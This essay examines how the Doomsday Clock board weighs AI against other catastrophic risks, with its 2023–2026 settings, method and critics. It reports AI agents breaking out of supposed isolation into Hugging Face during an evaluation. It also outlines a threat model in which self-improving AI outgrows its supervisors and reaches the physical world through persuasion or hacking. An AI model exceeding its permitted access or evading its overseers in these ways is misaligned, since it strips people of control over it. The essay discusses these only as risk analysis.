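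The second premise has held up less well. In January 2024 people mostly used language models to answer questions. AI agents now carry out long tasks online, and they can connect to systems that nobody chose to connect them to. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

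A defender of the board could reply that people still made the bad decision, by testing such agents without containing them properly. That is a fair criticism of those people, but the same reply would apply to any disaster AI could cause, since people build all AI. The reply therefore cannot help anyone decide whether AI is dangerous.

In the launch-button example, the catastrophe needs both the weapons and the connection to ChatGPT, and removing either would prevent it. Calling the weapons "the" threat is therefore a choice about classification. That choice does little harm here, because everybody already agrees that nuclear weapons are dangerous. It matters more when AI helps to create the weapon. The board counts an AI-designed pathogen as a biological threat, which makes AI itself look less dangerous than it might be.

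The board reasoned differently about mirror life, the separate biological danger in its 2026 remedies. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made any, and scientists would have to decide to do so, but the board still called mirror life a potentially existential threat, without blaming the danger on bad human decisions. It relied on a detailed assessment by 38 scientists from nine countries, who explained how mirror cells could find nutrients, escape immune systems and predators, and spread through most ecosystems.

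The real difference between mirror life and AI acting alone may be that the board had a published mechanism for mirror life that it found convincing, and it has cited nothing comparable for AI. Asking for such a mechanism would be a much better objection to the idea that AI is an existential threat than the physical-link argument.

### A danger of its own, or a distraction

People who consider AI a danger in itself mostly worry about systems more capable than today's. They fear that AI which improves itself could surpass the people supervising it, and that they could not correct it if its aims differed from theirs. Such a system could look for its own links to the physical world by persuading people or breaking into computers, so the physical-link argument offers little reassurance. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI,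 accused both companies in a post of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (reproduced in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*).

The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised by so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". He was commenting on Coxon's experience, which Coxon says was longer than that, and did not address the argument.

Others inside the industry share the worry. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of that risk over the next ten years. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter for September 2026 identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who also judged current models to be low-risk. Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, so it is best read as a sign of how worried a well-informed person is.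 In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed a statement asking for extinction risk from AI to be taken as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026).

Critics complain that the danger is speculative and that talking about it distracts from real harm. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed. The signatures of laboratory heads give this some support, though a resignation like Coxon's is hard to explain as marketing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives get rich.

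The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a related argument in the Guardian, which Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises. They think policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Their example, which Slashdot says has not yet been independently verified, appears to be the recent scare between the United States and China that *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) also describes. If the reports are right, the scare is strong evidence that present-day AI can worsen a crisis between nuclear powers, but it is not evidence about what a more capable system would do.

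The two complaints need separate answers. A speculative danger can still deserve attention, as the board accepted with mirror life. Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns depends on how people respond to it, and it doesn't always seem to. Slovic and Lin, for example, open their article with Coxon's resignation and use it to interest readers in the systems that armed forces have now.

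Some positions fall between the two camps. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported a Lancet study that named both dangers as possible but unlikely causes of extinction this century. "Malicious use" means people using AI to do harm, so the study lists AI alongside nuclear war without assuming that AI escapes control. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) puts more weight on how AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. The Bulletin's board has taken a position close to this in practice.

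### Where the Bulletin's own people stand

In her quoted remarks at the January 2026 announcement, Alexandra Bell spoke of rising catastrophic risks and declining cooperation but did not single out AI. Steve Fetter, a public policy professor with a background in arms control, spoke for the board on disruptive technologies. He criticised a "damn the torpedoes" approach to AI in Washington and said competition was making it harder to cooperate on AI's risks.

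Herbert Lin has concentrated on military decisions. He was on the board that signed the 2025 statement, which raised the question of how far machines would be allowed to make decisions "that could kill on a vast scale". His article with Slovic focuses instead on the people who nominally remain in charge. Lin and Slovic note that superintelligence does not yet exist and argue that nuclear war could start without it.

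An assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported for the Bulletin in *AI for peace* that over a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons on 16 July. The assembly warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged leaders to halt both arms races. That goes well beyond the guidelines the Science and Security Board had proposed in January. The declaration states its signatories' views and does not commit the board.

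In February 2026, Daniel Holz, the board's chair, appeared on the Doom Debates episode *Doomsday Clock Physicist Warns AI Is Major Threat to Humanity!* The host, Liron Shapira, asked him why the people who set the Clock did not treat rogue AI as the most urgent danger.

By September Holz was describing AI as an extremely urgent threat, according to 科技小蘑菇 (2026), *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹*, a Chinese report of an American interview published on 25 September. He compared AI, as a new and extraordinarily powerful technology, with the power of the atom. The article also reports that he put AI on a par with the Manhattan Project, and its headline calls AI the atomic bomb of this era. These comparisons show how powerful Holz thinks AI is, but not whether he thinks it could destroy humanity unaided. Asked about researchers' estimates of a roughly 10% chance of extinction from AI, he welcomed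 the fact that people around the world could at last discuss such risks.

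## What the time on the Clock can say about AI

In the February 2026 interview, Daniel Holz told Shapira that he put the chance of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at roughly 10 to 20%, with wide uncertainty. This was his own estimate, not the board's. Because of how the board sets the Clock, nobody could work out this or any other figure for AI from its time of 85 seconds to midnight.

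### How the board arrives at a time

Martyl Langsdorf first set the Clock at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good". Eugene Rabinowitch then moved the hand at his own discretion, after talking to scientists and experts in many countries, until he died in 1973 and a board took over. Kennette Benedict gave this history in a Q&A reproduced in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), where she compared the Bulletin to a doctor making a diagnosis. The board makes a judgement based on things it can measure, such as warhead numbers, carbon dioxide levels and the rate of sea-level rise, and things it can't, such as whether governments will keep their agreements. None of her examples of measurements concerns AI, which had only just entered the Clock statements.

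Holz told Shapira that experts on each kind of danger write white papers about the past year and present them to the rest of the board. He said the biologists are always the most terrifying. The members also talk to outside experts, including the Board of Sponsors, and hold discussions until they reach a consensus. "There's no math involved," Holz said, though he would like some and has been working on a "doomsday equation".

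John Mecklin was more guarded in 2016. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* reported him as saying that the Bulletin's policy was not to reveal "the exact specifics", but that the time did not come from an equation. The Bulletin publishes its reasons each January without a formula or a weight for each danger. Judging by Holz's description, it probably does not use weights.

The Bulletin describes the Clock as a warning about the present, not a forecast. Rabinowitch wrote that it was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs" of international politics, and that it should reflect basic changes in a continuous danger. That view is hard to reconcile with the board's present routine, in which, according to Holz, the basic question is whether things have got better or worse over the past year. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin's interviewee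 said the organization asks the experts to "set aside all nuance" when they answer.

A year is also a long time in AI. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said in 2022 that the board could move the hand at any time. It chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine, because it had already taken the rising tension into account. It did not move the hand in July 2026 either, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Clock in December 2026 therefore still reflects what the board thought about AI in January.

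In *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a January 2018 interview in The New Republic, Lawrence Krauss, who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, called the number on the Clock "frankly arbitrary" and said that what mattered was the direction of the move. He also expected the steps to shrink as the hand got closer to midnight, since people want some room left before doomsday.

### The settings from 2023 to 2026

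| January | Seconds to midnight | Move towards midnight | Share of the seconds that had remained | Share of the original seven minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 10 seconds | 10% | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 90 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 | 89 | 1 second | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 2026 | 85 | 4 seconds | 4.5% | 0.95% |

The 2026 move of four seconds was only about 1% of the original seven minutes and about 4.5% of the 89 seconds that remained. If Krauss was right about shrinking steps, neither percentage means much. The move was four times as large as the one in 2025, but that does not necessarily mean the board had become four times as worried.

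The 2024 setting shows the difficulty best. The board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technologies, but it did not change the time. It may have thought that AI had added nothing to the danger, or that a lower nuclear threat from the war in Ukraine had offset what AI added. The war had dominated the 2023 setting, and board member Alexander Glaser said at the 2024 announcement that the nuclear threat from it had decreased, according to Schmidt (2024), in *Doomsday Clock holds global disaster at 90 seconds to midnight*. Holz explained that too little had changed to reverse the threats behind the 2023 setting, which fits either reading.

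In 2026 the board moved the Clock four seconds closer to midnight, citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, AI and the rise of autocracy. The Clock's single time doesn't show how much of that change was due to AI, which could account for all four seconds or none.

Even a formula would not fully solve this, because the dangers interact. Holz described to Shapira a case much like the board's 2024 launch-button example and asked whether AI or the weapons would have ended civilisation.

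Some invented numbers show why the question has no single answer. Suppose that nuclear weapons alone carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, that AI alone carries 0.2%, and that the combination adds another 0.5%, for a total of 1.7%. Eliminating AI would lower the total by 0.7 percentage points, and eliminating nuclear weapons would lower it by 1.5. Those reductions add up to 2.2, more than the total, because both include the 0.5 from the combination. Somebody has to decide which danger to attribute that 0.5 to, and data can't settle the choice. Holz said that in his own attempts at an equation, even mild interactions changed the result radically.

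### Consistency, alarm and politics

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his book *Enlightenment Now*, called the Clock a political stunt. He pointed out that it stood farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis (seven minutes), than in the far calmer 2007 (five minutes).

Benedict had already answered part of this. She wrote that the crisis lasted ten days and that too little information was available at the time to judge it. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct telephone line and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved the hand back to 12 minutes. That is a fair defence of leaving the hand alone in October 1962, and it fits Rabinowitch's idea of the Clock, but it does not explain why 2007 should be worse than 1962. *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*, published in The National Interest in 2015, makes a similar complaint, noting that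 the hand had last stood at three minutes in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly sixty thousand nuclear weapons.

The Bulletin says that 85 seconds to midnight is the closest the Clock has ever been. One explanation is that the board now counts more dangers, starting with climate change in 2007 and now including AI. The record may be partly due to this longer list, which makes it awkward to treat it as a fact about the world.

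Alex Barasch, writing in Slate in 2018, objected to putting humanity on "permanent, blanket high-alert" and complained that the Bulletin neither explained its method nor tried to quantify it. In *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* (2023), the journalist James Ball compared the Clock to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, asked whether anyone had peer-reviewed it, and saw little difference between the Bulletin and a doomsday cult.

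The critics are mostly right about method, and Krauss conceded this. The best reply comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, speaking as executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who said that there is little data on events so rare or unprecedented, but that the Clock is still valuable because it rests on "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis". That is a good reason to read the analysis, but a weaker reason to pay attention to the time on the Clock.

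On whether the Clock is permanently alarmed, Benedict wrote in 2015 that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as towards it. This was generous even then, since the count was eight moves away and 13 towards. The count is now eight and 19, and the last move away was in 2010. Since the board first named AI in 2015, the hand has either stayed still or moved forward, so no year's setting has shown good news about AI, or about anything else, outweighing the bad.

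Conservative critics say the Clock is partisan. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026) argued that it no longer simply measures danger but "signals alignment". The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) called it a political performance that serves a progressive narrative. Responding to an earlier version of the charge, Benedict said that human survival is not a political agenda and that the hand had moved back as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. In fact, six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans.

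The text of the statements is more open to the charge than the Clock's settings are. The 2026 statement asks Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy" and describes the revocation of Biden's AI order as a dangerous preference for innovation over safety. The board may well be right about both, but a reader who thinks light regulation of AI is safer will see this as one side of a policy argument.

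### One scale for unlike dangers

Live Science's *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?*, from 2016, reports that Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a "grab bag of threats" had muddied the Clock's symbolism. He had explained the underlying problem in The Conversation a year earlier. He wrote that a clock could track something slow and predictable, such as the evolution of the sun, but that earthquakes and natural pandemics call for probabilities because they grow from tiny, effectively random causes. Human-made dangers are even harder to predict, because people react to predictions (including the Clock) and the whole system of risk keeps changing.

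The dangers also unfold at very different speeds. Scientific American's writer pointed out that a nuclear war could devastate the world within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a minute on the Clock could stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. The historian Alex Wellerstein wrote in *Nuclear threats?* (2023) that a nuclear crisis can flare up within a week and cool substantially within a year, while climate change is neither sudden nor quickly resolved. He thought climate change might need its own symbol.

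AI makes this worse because experts disagree about both whether the catastrophe can happen and when. Holz spoke of a "cloud of uncertainty" around it. If the board moved the hand for AI, the Clock would look the same whether the board thought a disaster was unlikely but close or likely but decades away.

The Bulletin responds that ranking the dangers misses the point. Benedict compared it to arguing in a burning house about whether smoke or a falling timber is the better way to die. Holz said that the board treats the dangers equally, and that all of them need the international cooperation that governments are now tearing apart. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it does little to help a government or donor divide a limited budget between AI and, say, pandemics.

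Separate estimates of likelihood and harm are more useful for that purpose. The Lancet study that Common Dreams reported, for example, distinguished how likely each danger is from how much harm it would do. The Clock combines the two, so a reader can't tell a probable disaster from an improbable but total one.

Holz's personal estimates are more specific. His best guess for the chance of civilisation ending from any cause, over something like a century, was 30 or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%, and he would be "shocked" if the true figure were below 20%. His 10 to 20% for uncontrolled AI covers a shorter period and a different outcome, so dividing one figure by the other would not give AI's share of the danger. Both are guesses, but other people can dispute them because each is tied to a particular event and a rough date.

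Shapira complained that nobody reading the 2026 statement would guess that the board's chair thought the risk so high. Holz replied that misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, comes up in the board's discussions. He called it "definitely one of the reasons" for the board's growing concern about AI, although the statement does not list it. He expected later statements to be more specific.

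Two years earlier, in February 2024, Bronson said of AI that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". She was describing the board's position and Holz was giving his own, so the two remarks do not prove that the board changed its mind. If it did, any effect on the Clock is part of the move from 90 to 85 seconds to midnight.

### Headlines and influence

Some headlines in January 2026 gave AI more prominence than the board had. The Associated Press's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) listed AI third in its full headline, after nuclear weapons and climate change. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) put "unregulated AI" first, followed by mirror life, and left nuclear weapons out of the headline. The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) named no particular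 danger.

The main text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) has about 320 words on nuclear weapons, 220 on the life sciences, 200 on climate change and 130 on AI. Another 30 or so words on AI-designed pathogens appear under the life sciences. Word counts are a crude guide to how the board weighed these threats, but readers have no better one. Someone who saw only Live Science's headline would probably conclude that AI had driven the move, which the statement does not support.

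The evidence that the Clock changes opinion or policy is thin. Krauss argued that governments do nothing about dangers the public has not noticed, and he cited the Clock's place in everyday language and in Hollywood as proof of its impact, though these show only that it is famous. Scientific American's writer noted that the Clock was trending on Twitter on the day of the 2016 announcement but doubted that many people would mention it the next day. In 2026 a 404 Media reporter who had watched the ritual for a decade admitted feeling "numb and cynical" about it, although Alexandra Bell said it was worth preserving.

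Ball thought the Clock might even do harm. He said research on mobilising people against existential threats shows that hope matters at least as much as fear, but he did not name any of it. Krauss believed the Clock does offer hope, because the Bulletin points out every year that the problems are solvable, though he had no survey showing that people find it hopeful.

The clearest example of influence on AI policy in Holz's interview came from his university laboratory, XLab. He said one of its former students played a major role in passing New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models.
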